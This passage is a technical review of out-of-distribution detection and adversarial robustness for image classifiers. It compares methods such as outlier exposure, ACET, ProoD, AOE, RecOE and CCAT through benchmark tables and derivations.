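ACET's results are more mixed, with two of the three CIFAR-10 networks holding up well and the third collapsing, although all used essentially the same idea. Attack strength doesn't fully explain the difference, because the network that kept 80.5% and the one that fell to 4.0% faced the same attack. The networks also differ in architecture, training outliers and training radius. Meinke and colleagues report that both ACET and ATOM sometimes learn almost no robustness for no obvious reason. Anyone who uses ACET therefore has to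 attack the finished network instead of relying on published results.

A detector can have an AUROC that looks acceptable under attack and still fail at a working threshold. For the retrained networks on the same pair of datasets, Meinke and colleagues measured FPR95 under attack, which is the share of attacked outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. It was 99.5% for ACET, 98.8% for ATOM and 99.9% for outlier exposure.

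Uniform noise was much harder to attack in these small balls. Outlier exposure kept an AUROC of 98.2% on CIFAR-10, although it had failed on every noise image in the earlier test, which used large ellipsoids. A claim of robustness around noise is therefore hard to interpret without the size and shape of the attacked region.

### What a certificate adds

Certificates differ in what they bound and in the ball they cover. CCU bounds the two densities at the edge of an ellipsoid. To cover an L-infinity ball, the ellipsoid has to be so large that the bound becomes useless even around uniform noise. GOOD, the method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, passes intervals through the network instead. If one unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer limits the differences between logits and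 thus the confidence. Such bounds hold for every input in the ball, but they are often loose because the units may not reach their extremes together, so GOOD trains the network to make the bounds small. ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, certifies only a separate small network that estimates p(in|x), the probability that the input is in-distribution. If $\bar p$ is its certified maximum in the ball, the combined confidence cannot exceed

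$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar p.$$

With ten classes and $\bar p$ = 0.14, for example, the limit is 22.6%, however confident the main classifier becomes. (CCU and ProoD can also guarantee near-uniform predictions far from the data.)

A GOOD network trained on SVHN house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% around CIFAR-100 images, close to the 99.4% that ACET reached under attack without any guarantee. On MNIST with letters as outliers, the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%, which made the certificate almost worthless, although the network separated unaltered letters from digits better than any other method, with an AUROC of 99.0%.

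On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, both certified methods are weaker:

| Method | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, bounds on the easiest 80% of training outliers | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, bounds on all training outliers | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| ProoD | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |

ProoD's true worst-case AUROC lies between 46.1% and 46.8%, so a better attack could lower the measured value by at most 0.7 percentage points. A successful ACET network scored 74.5% or 80.5% under attack, but its true worst case could be anywhere below that. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC is slightly worse than chance, and its FPR95 under attack was 99.7%. On CIFAR-100, its guaranteed AUROC was only 17.3%, while a retrained ATOM network kept 50.3% under attack. But that network classified only 68.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with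 77.2% for ProoD.

Certified training generalized better to larger attacks. When Meinke and colleagues raised the radius from 0.01 to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, the retrained ACET and ATOM networks fell to 1.1% and 1.3%, while ProoD still guaranteed 39.2%.

### Robust detectors from 2022 to 2026

Later methods have mostly kept ALOE's principle of attacking both labelled images and outliers during training. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) introduced ATD, which leaves classification to the original network and trains a separate discriminator on features from an adversarially trained model. Its training data are real in-distribution images, real outliers and generated outliers. ATD attacks only the real images, because attacking the generated outliers made training unstable. In the survey by Karunanayake and colleagues, the AUROC under attack at a radius of 8/255 is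 69.3% for ATD and 88.9% for ATOM, although they describe ATD as clearly better than all earlier methods. The entries in the survey's table come from different attacks, radii and outliers, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

It is less clear whether training needs to include attacks on outliers. The ATD paper treats adversarial training on labelled images as making a classifier robust only for those images. But Meinke and colleagues tested a public CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way and found "remarkably strong" robustness around outliers as well. Adding ProoD's certified network improved robustness further in almost every test. Megyeri and colleagues conclude that matching the detection score to the training method matters more than either choice alone.

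*HALO* (2025) continues ALOE's approach with joint training for robust classification and robust detection. Its tests include attackers of different strengths and attacks transferred from other networks, the kind that exposed CEDA's weakness. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) detects outliers by running a small search at test time that perturbs each input to try to lower its detection score. The scores of outliers tend to fall further than those of in-distribution inputs. The method works with an existing network, preferably an adversarially trained one. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) also proposes a robust detector.

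Attacks are also no longer limited to small ε-balls. The survey describes EvG, a method that searches through rotations, colour changes and the output of a generator for the outlier that a detector scores as most in-distribution. ATOM's AUROC against EvG was 69.4%. Training within an ε-ball offers no particular protection against such changes, because even a slight rotation can alter many pixel values by far more than ε.

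*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for using only one PGD attack and averages its own results over six conditions, five with an attack and one without. Using more attacks makes a test harder to pass by accident, but an average is the wrong summary for a worst-case claim. A detector with an AUROC of 90% in five conditions and 0% in the sixth would average 75%, and an attacker would choose the sixth. For each image, Bitterwolf and colleagues instead kept the highest confidence that any of their attacks reached.

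## Do real images make better training outliers than noise?

Most outliers that reach a classifier are unoptimized inputs, such as photographs of things it has no class for. Noise training does little to lower confidence on these. A CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA was as confident on CIFAR-100 images as one trained normally. Outlier exposure uses real images as training outliers. It gives little protection against attacks, but it detects many unaltered photographs that noise training misses.

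### Fine-tuning on 80 Million Tiny Images

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a 40-layer network normally for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 10 with cross-entropy to uniform as the penalty and λ = 0.5. Fine-tuning began at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original rate. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose pictures are 32 pixels square, like those in CIFAR. For classifiers of larger images, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes of photos, and left out the images in its 1,000-class subset, ImageNet-1K.

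They never trained or tuned on the test outliers. They removed all CIFAR images from the training outliers and chose λ using a separate set of artificial outliers, such as averages of two training images or images cut into 16 shuffled patches. They then evaluated one network per task on every kind of test outlier.

The table gives averages over 10 runs and several kinds of test outlier. For FPR95, outliers are the positive class here.

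| Trained on | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

These averages combine very easy outliers with very hard ones. Some of the individual AUROCs are:

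| Trained on | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 33.7% | 76.5% |
| Places365 | 69 other scene categories | 61.5% | 63.1% |

CEDA also improved the detection of SVHN images, so real photographs have no clear advantage there. They do have an advantage on CIFAR-100 images, where a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC rose by 5.4 points with outlier exposure and fell by 0.6 with CEDA. The two studies used different networks, so only the changes are comparable. But training on photographs barely helped the CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images, or the scene classifier detect unfamiliar scenes.

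Training on photographs also improved the detection of noise, though the Tiny ImageNet classifier reached an AUROC of only 76.5% on Gaussian noise. Much of this shortfall came from using confidence as the detection score. Confidence is the probability of just one of the 200 classes, while the training penalty pushes all 200 probabilities toward equality. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored the same network by its cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, the AUROC rose to 97.1%.

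They checked the level of confidence as well as the ranking. Half of the test inputs were outliers, and every prediction on an outlier counted as wrong. With temperature scaling alone, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.4 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 14.7 for CIFAR-100. Adding outlier exposure reduced the gap to 9.3 for CIFAR-10 and 8.2 for CIFAR-100.

### Why photographs teach more than noise

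A network can lower the penalty by using any feature that separates the outliers from the labelled data. With noise as the outliers, it can use graininess or a lack of sharp edges, neither of which depends on what an image shows. These shortcuts mostly disappear when the outliers come from Tiny Images, because both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection. The labelled images and outliers then have the same resolution and similar blur, colours and compression. The main remaining difference is content, so the network has to use it to lower the penalty.

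Hendrycks and colleagues saw the same effect in text. When they processed the outlier sentences to look more like the labelled text, detection improved significantly. They argue that without this step, the network can learn to identify the outliers from easy cues, which makes it a weaker detector.

Using outliers from the same source also has a drawback. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but other photographs of cats and trucks remain in the collection of 80 million. The penalty then trains the network to be unsure about things it should recognize. According to the formula for the ideal prediction, this should do little harm as long as such images are rare. If the weighted density of outliers around a clear CIFAR-10 cat is one hundredth of the in-distribution density, the ideal confidence is still 99.1%.

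### Size, diversity and closeness

The outlier set does not have to be huge. Because fine-tuning was short, the experiments often used only about 1% of Tiny Images, and cutting the set to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

The diversity of the outliers matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as its outlier set, which also has 50,000 images but only ten classes, and detection hardly improved. They then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector flags most outliers and little else. It was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added little. In the main experiment, this measure was 59.2% with ordinary training and 90.5% with Tiny Images as outliers, so ten classes seem to provide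 more than half of the benefit.

The training outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers. Training an SVHN classifier with natural photographs as outliers cut its FPR95 on emojis and icons from 11.4% to 0.3%. Replacing Wikipedia sentences with Project Gutenberg books as the training outliers for a film review classifier changed its average AUROC only slightly, from 89.3% to 90.1%.

Using training outliers close to the labelled data has mixed effects. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, the network improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse at detecting noise. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) exposed CIFAR-100 classifiers to SVHN, CIFAR-10 or generated images close to CIFAR-100, tested them on Tiny ImageNet, and found that the close ones worked better.

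A lack of diversity may also explain why SVHN images, which show only house numbers, made worse training outliers for CIFAR-10 than the GAN samples of Lee and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues got much better results than with the GAN alone by fine-tuning their GAN-trained networks on Tiny Images, which cut FPR95 from 37.3% to 11.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.2% to 49.0% on CIFAR-100.

### How much can a few outliers teach?

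Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, tested how small the outlier set can be. In their main test, one CIFAR-10 class (airplanes, for example) counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies. They trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate the normal class from random web images, without showing it any of the other nine classes. It reached an AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on a similar test with 30 ImageNet classes. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat the best earlier result on the ImageNet test, which was 91.6%.

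They also tried training with a single outlier, this time using a method that pulls the features of normal images towards a central point and pushes those of outliers away. With the best outlier they could find for each class, AUROC was 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. With the worst, it was 43.3% on CIFAR-10, which is below chance. An evolutionary search had selected these images by their test results, so the high figures show how much a model can learn from one image, but nobody could expect to pick such an image in advance. Images with colours similar to the normal class were more often among the worst choices, which suggests that outliers close to the normal class help only when there are enough of them.

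Low-confidence training may still need more than a few outliers. A single class of airplanes is fairly uniform, so the network needs to learn only one simple boundary. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test, with nine classes as normal and one as the anomaly, they needed more outliers for good results. An ordinary classifier with 10 or 100 classes is closer to this reversed test.

On some tasks, even a large set of random photographs helps very little as training outliers. On a dataset of manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws, the two-way classifier reached only about 66%, while a specialized method without such outliers reached about 99%. Adding more photographs hardly changed the result. A picture of a truck differs from a picture of a good screw in so many ways that the network can tell them apart without learning to detect scratches.

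Suitable outliers can also be hard to get. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of translation from a less widely spoken language and detecting machine defects by sound. Defects are rare, so recordings of them are too. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) added outliers to training with a different loss, which separates their features from those of the labelled data. On outliers close to the training data, AUROC rose only from 93.9% to 94.1%. But outlier exposure has worked well for ordinary English text. With Wikipedia sentences as training outliers, a classifier of newsgroup posts wrongly flagged 4.9% of such posts instead of 42.4%, at the threshold that catches 90% of outliers.

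Large pretrained models reduce the need for outliers in another way. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can compare an image with the phrases "a photo of an airplane" and "a photo of something". Liznerski and colleagues found that CLIP, without any training on the task, reached an AUROC of 98.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, and that fine-tuning it with outliers raised this to 99.6%. On handwritten digits, which photo captions rarely describe, CLIP alone reached only 59.0%, and fine-tuning with outliers raised that to 96.0%.

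### Does the outlier set give away the test?

A classifier trained with thousands of bottle images as outliers will have low confidence on bottles. If the test outliers also include bottles, the experiment measures ordinary learning from examples and gives little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Such overlap is hard to rule out with a collection as broad as Tiny Images, because removing the CIFAR-100 test images leaves other pictures of the same objects.

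The creators of Tiny Images withdrew the collection in 2020, after other researchers had found offensive labels and images in it. Later studies therefore needed a replacement, and some also controlled the overlap between training and test outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, built new outlier sets for OpenOOD, a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. They say that overlapping categories in the first version had, unnoticed, turned detection into a trivial classification task.

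For the two CIFAR datasets, the training outliers come from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. Removing 203 classes related to CIFAR leaves 597 classes, called TIN-597, which share no category with the test outliers. For ImageNet-200, a classifier of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, the other 800 classes are the training outliers.

OpenOOD reports near and far outliers separately. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. These are the AUROCs of an 18-layer network, averaged over three runs, with confidence as the score:

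| Trained on | Near, ordinary training | Near, outlier exposure | Far, ordinary training | Far, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

On both CIFAR datasets, outlier exposure still helps when training and test outliers share no category, so category overlap cannot fully explain its success. But the training outliers (TIN-597) and some of the near test outliers (Tiny ImageNet) both come from ImageNet, while the CIFAR images come from Tiny Images. A network could therefore detect those test outliers by learning what a shrunken ImageNet photograph looks like.

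This cue is missing for ImageNet-200, where labelled images and training outliers both come from ImageNet-1K. Outlier exposure raised AUROC there by only 1.5 points on near outliers and lowered it by 1.1 points on far ones. But source cues cannot be the full explanation. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, the labelled images, the training outliers and the CIFAR-100 test outliers all came from Tiny Images, and outlier exposure still raised AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%. The difficulty of the ImageNet task may also contribute to the weak results on ImageNet-200.

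For far outliers at this scale, methods that use no outlier data do better. ASH, which removes or simplifies some of a trained network's activations, reached 93.9% on ImageNet-200, compared with 89.0% for outlier exposure. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet-1K because it was hard to find training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers, and no method of this kind had yet succeeded there.

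### Harder outliers

Many successors of outlier exposure keep its uniform target and look for more informative outliers. MixOE blends labelled images with outliers. DOE transforms outliers to make them harder for the current network, and DAL searches for the worst-case distribution close to that of the outliers. OCL replaces the uniform target with an extra class for outliers.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods under the OpenOOD protocol. Its FPR95 treats in-distribution images as the positive class, so it is not comparable with the figures Hendrycks and colleagues originally reported. Every method in the table uses outliers except ordinary training and T2FNorm, which normalizes features during training.

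| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.2% | 31.7% | 54.8% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| T2FNorm | 26.5% | 12.8% | 58.5% | 51.3% | 55.7% | 25.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 35.2% |
| MixOE | 51.5% | 33.8% | 55.2% | 63.9% | 58.0% | 40.1% |
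| DOE | 20.4% | 15.6% | 37.8% | 45.4% | 54.1% | 37.6% |
| DAL | 20.9% | 21.4% | 35.3% | 47.3% | 51.9% | 35.8% |
| OCL | 22.6% | 14.4% | 30.5% | 51.1% | 51.6% | 34.3% |
| AOE, joint training | 17.4% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 46.1% | 50.8% | 33.1% |

MixOE, DOE and DAL beat plain outlier exposure, the 2018 method, in only 3 of their 18 results. Compared with T2FNorm, outlier exposure is better on near outliers and worse on far ones for all three datasets. So real training outliers help most with inputs that resemble the task, where noise training also failed.

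In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two more ways to obtain harder outliers, using other networks and outlier sets. POEM selects outliers near the boundary of the labelled data, and DivOE alters outliers adversarially to extend their range. FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 13.8% for plain outlier exposure, 17.8% for POEM and 11.7% for DivOE, and the corresponding figures on ImageNet-1K were 61.9%, 67.8% and 60.1%. MixOE matched outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 in these tests but was far behind it in those of Wan and colleagues, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setup.

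### Is the uniform target too blunt?

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target itself. Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and the outlier is a school bus. The uniform target assigns equal probability to all three classes, although the bus looks more like a truck. They call this loss of information over-softening and argue that it makes outliers harder to detect.

Their method, AOE, replaces the uniform target with a flattened version of the network's own prediction, $\mathrm{softmax}(f(z)/T)$, and learns the temperature T during training. If an outlier's logits for cat, dog and truck are 0, 0 and 3, the network gives truck a probability of 90.9%. At T = 5, the target is 47.7% for truck and 26.2% each for cat and dog. Training on this target should lower the network's confidence on the outlier while keeping truck the most likely class.

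For cross-entropy to a fixed target, the gradient on the top logit is the predicted probability minus the target. In this example, the gradient is 0.43 with AOE's target and 0.58 with the uniform target, so AOE also lowers the top logit, but less strongly. At a temperature above 1, only the uniform prediction equals its own flattened version, so a network trained on outliers alone would still end up predicting uniform probabilities. The smaller gradient makes a difference because training balances it against the gradient from the loss on labelled images.

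AOE beat plain outlier exposure in all six columns of the table, most clearly on far outliers for CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell from 54.8% to 46.1%. The reason for the improvement is less certain. The theory behind AOE gives an upper bound on the gap between average confidence on in-distribution images and on outliers. This bound limits the best possible result, but it doesn't prove that the uniform target performs worse. Random soft targets, which contain no information about trucks or buses, also reduced FPR95 on the far CIFAR-100 outliers, to 50.2%. That is about half of AOE's improvement, although results varied by several points between runs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using a less rigid target.

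On ImageNet-200, T2FNorm still had the lowest average FPR95 over near and far outliers, at 40.5%, compared with 42.0% for AOE.

### Using features instead of confidence

Shen and colleagues use the outliers to train a detector on the network's features. Their method, RecOE, learns two subspaces of the feature space, one for labelled images and one for outliers. It projects an image's feature vector onto each subspace and measures how much of the vector is lost:

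$$E_j(x) = \lVert \hat z_j - U_j U_j^{\top}\hat z_j\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_j$ is the normalized feature vector, centred on the average of group j, and the columns of $U_j$ span the subspace. The detection score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the in-distribution subspace, so in-distribution images score high. Training makes each subspace fit its own group well and the other group badly, and adjusts the network's features at the same time.

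RecOE achieved an FPR95 of 4.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for outlier exposure, and 36.3% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 61.9%. These improvements are large, but several details of the tests may exaggerate them. For example, one of the CIFAR-10 test sets consists of resized scene images that Zhang and colleagues exclude from OpenOOD because visible artefacts make them too easy to detect.

On ImageNet-1K, the best method without outliers reached an FPR95 of 48.6%, but it used a classifier with 68.7% accuracy, while the full RecOE network had 75.7%. When Shen and colleagues froze the weaker classifier and trained only the two subspaces, FPR95 was 46.8%. With the same classifier, RecOE's advantage shrinks from 12.3 percentage points to 1.8.

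RecOE's biggest gain was on near outliers for ImageNet-1K, where FPR95 was 41.2%, compared with 63.3% for the next best method. The training outliers came from ImageNet-21K, which also supplies 980 categories for a common test set of near outliers. If the two overlap, the earlier objection applies here too. In another test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet-1K classes as labelled data and 800 others as outliers. FPR95 fell only from 69.2% to 63.6%, but AUROC also dropped, from 85.8% to 80.8%. As with ImageNet-200, most of the benefit disappeared when labelled images and training outliers came from the same source.

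RecOE also has a different goal from low-confidence training. Its loss has no term that makes predictions on outliers uniform, so the classifier can stay overconfident on an outlier even when the separate score detects it.

### An outlier class for diseased leaves

The result can depend greatly on how a network learns from its outliers, as a study of apple leaves shows. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained an 18-layer network on 8,527 photographs to tell healthy leaves from four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, pictures that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The table gives AUROCs on three kinds of test outlier.

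| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes/no outputs, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Explicit outlier class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Shah treats the outlier class as an upper bound rather than a fair competitor because it requires labelled outliers, although outlier exposure used the same 1,600 images and labelling them as outliers takes no extra work. The network with the outlier class started from general ImageNet weights and saw outliers throughout its training, while outlier exposure fine-tuned an already trained leaf classifier at a low learning rate. The network with the outlier class also replaced the softmax with separate yes/no outputs, which helped considerably even without outliers.

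When Bitterwolf and colleagues gave both methods the same training, neither had a consistent advantage, so the near-perfect scores are probably largely due to these other differences. Hendrycks and colleagues found that exposing a CIFAR-10 network to outliers from the start of training cut FPR95 from 9.5% to 6.2%. Shah also tried this on the leaves, but training did not converge reliably with so few images.

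Energy fine-tuning allows a fairer comparison, because it used the same outliers and started from the same leaf classifier as outlier exposure. Its score is the energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which is low when at least one logit is large. Unlike softmax probabilities, the energy reflects the overall size of the logits. The penalty raises the energy of outliers and lowers that of leaves. On flowers, the outliers most similar to leaves, energy fine-tuning raised AUROC from 82.6% to 95.2%.

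## What happens when perturbed training images get near-uniform targets?

A classifier can be confidently wrong on a slightly altered training image as well as on noise or an unrelated photograph. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network to assign the original label to even the worst version of each image in its epsilon-ball. A perfectly trained network would be confident of the correct label everywhere in the ball.

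The loss doesn't constrain predictions outside the ball. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) argue that a network can't sensibly extend high-confidence predictions into that space, because the label has to change somewhere between an image of a 2 and an image of a 7. It can extend a uniform prediction, which favors no label. Their method, CCAT, therefore uses the correct label as the target at the image itself and gradually changes the target to uniform towards the edge of the ball. At test time, the classifier rejects inputs on which its confidence is low.

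ACET had made adversarial photographs easier to detect as a side effect. CCAT, which Hein also worked on, trains for this directly.

### A target that fades with distance

CCAT leaves half of each batch unaltered and trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy. Each image x in the other half, with label y, goes through these steps:

1. Search the epsilon-ball for the change δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability, $\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x+\delta)$.
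2. Compute from the size of δ how much of the true label should remain:

$$s(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

3. Give class y a target probability of $s(\delta) + (1-s(\delta))/K$ and every other class $(1-s(\delta))/K$.
4. Train on the altered image with cross-entropy to this target.

CCAT searches for a perturbation that raises the probability of a wrong class, whereas standard adversarial training searches for one that lowers the probability of the true class. CCAT does this because an attacker must also get past the rejection threshold. If the search finds nothing better than the original image, the perturbation δ is zero and the target is the true label.

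Stutz and colleagues call the formula for s the power transition and set ρ to 10, which makes the target fall very quickly. These are the values for ten classes, with ρ = 1 for comparison:

| Largest change, as a share of ε | Weight s, ρ = 10 | Target for the true class, ρ = 10 | Target for the true class, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.599 | 63.9% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 0.349 | 41.4% | 91.0% |
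| 20% | 0.107 | 19.7% | 82.0% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10.1% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

For colour images, ε was 0.03, or about 7.7 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. At a tenth of that distance, less than one level, the target has already dropped to 41%. The targets are therefore near-uniform across most of the ball and rise sharply only close to the training image. Stutz and colleagues wanted this so that the network would continue to make near-uniform predictions beyond the ball's edge.

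In their tests with a single type of attack, the steep fall in target confidence helped only moderately. On CIFAR-10, the error after rejection was 72.4% with ρ = 1 and 63.0% with ρ = 10. On SVHN, it was 43.0% with ρ = 1, 38.5% with ρ = 10, and lowest with ρ = 6, at 32.8%. They kept ρ = 10 because it held up better against attacks not used in training.

### Two classes within one epsilon-ball

Stutz and colleagues also prove that on some problems adversarial training must make mistakes that CCAT can avoid. Their example has only two inputs, x = 0, which is always in class 2, and x = ε, which is always in class 1. A share $p_0$ of the data lies at 0. The task is trivial, but each point lies in the other's ε-ball.

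If a network labels both points correctly, the worst perturbation of each point moves it to the other. With half of each batch altered, the training examples at x = 0 are unaltered ones labelled 2, with weight $p_0$, and altered ones from ε labelled 1, with weight $1-p_0$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives class 2 a probability of $p_0$. The mixture of labels at x = ε is the same, so the best prediction there is too. The best network therefore gives both points the label of the more common class, and its error is $\min(p_0, 1-p_0)$ even without an attack. Training only on altered examples leads to the same result.

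With CCAT, the altered examples carry a softened label. At x = 0, the total weights become

$$\text{class 2: } p_0 + (1-p_0)\,\frac{1-s(\epsilon)}{2}, \qquad \text{class 1: } (1-p_0)\,\frac{1+s(\epsilon)}{2}.$$

Class 2 wins if $s(\epsilon) < p_0/(1-p_0)$. The other point gives the mirrored condition, so the network gets both right if

$$s(\epsilon) < \min\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right).$$

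The power transition has s(ε) = 0, so this holds for any mixture of the two classes. With $p_0$ = 0.8, adversarial training misclassifies 20% of the data, while CCAT classifies all of it correctly, with 90% confidence at x = 0 and 60% at x = ε.

Stutz and colleagues say this achieves both accuracy and robustness, but the proof covers only accuracy. An attacker can still move an example from 0 to ε, where the network will mislabel it with 60% confidence. A threshold above 60% would stop the attack, but it would also reject every genuine example at ε. This situation should be rare for photographs, since two pictures of different things would have to agree to within 0.03 at all 3,072 pixel values.

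### Robust error with a reject option

To test CCAT, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that keeps 99% of the correctly classified clean images in a held-out set. They did not use attacked images to choose it. For CCAT on SVHN, the threshold was about 0.6.

The usual robust error is the share of test images that an attacker can get misclassified. With rejection, the attacker must also get the altered image accepted, so they define

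$$\text{robust error} = \frac{\text{images with an accepted, misclassified version in the ball}}{\text{images with any accepted version in the ball}}.$$

The unaltered image counts as one of the versions. If the classifier rejects every version of 20 images out of 1,000, and the attacker finds a version that it accepts and mislabels for 392 of the remaining 980, the robust error is 392/980 = 40%. Under this rule, rejecting an altered image does not count as an error, however small the change.

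The table compares CCAT with a form of adversarial training that, like CCAT, leaves half of each batch unaltered. Both could reject inputs and were trained only on the attack in the first row. Several methods generated the attacks, and a test image counts as broken if any of them succeeded.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
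| Each pixel value changes by up to 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each pixel value changes by up to 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean distance (L2) up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of all changes (L1) up to 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Any change to 10 pixel values | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a border 3 pixels wide | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

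On SVHN, CCAT does better than adversarial training in every row, and adversarial training fails almost completely against L2 and L1 attacks. On CIFAR-10, CCAT does worse on the attack used in training, and both methods fail when the radius is doubled. On MNIST, CCAT also does worse on the training attack, with an error of 7.4% against 1.7%. But when the radius grows from 0.3 to 0.4, adversarial training's error rises to 100% and CCAT's only to 11.9%.

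CCAT depends entirely on rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold. Without rejection, its error under a single type of attack was 91.0% on SVHN and 95.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.9% and 61.3% for adversarial training. Training towards uniform targets leaves the predicted label easy to change, so CCAT doesn't help a system that has to answer every time.

### Why weak attacks flatter CCAT

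The plateau that should make CCAT safe also makes it hard to test, since PGD stalls on flat predictions. Stutz and colleagues knew this and built a stronger version of PGD. After each step, it checks whether the wrong class has become more probable. If not, it undoes the step and reduces the step size. They call this backtracking. These are the robust errors on SVHN for different versions of the search:

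| Search | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps from the original image, no backtracking | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| 40 steps from the original image | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 steps from the original image | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 steps from the original image | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 2,000 steps from the original image | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 steps from a random point | 51.8% | 5.2% |

A tester who ran 200 steps would have concluded that CCAT was almost perfectly robust. The starting point also matters, because a random point probably already lies on the plateau, while the original image is on the spike, where the prediction still changes quickly.

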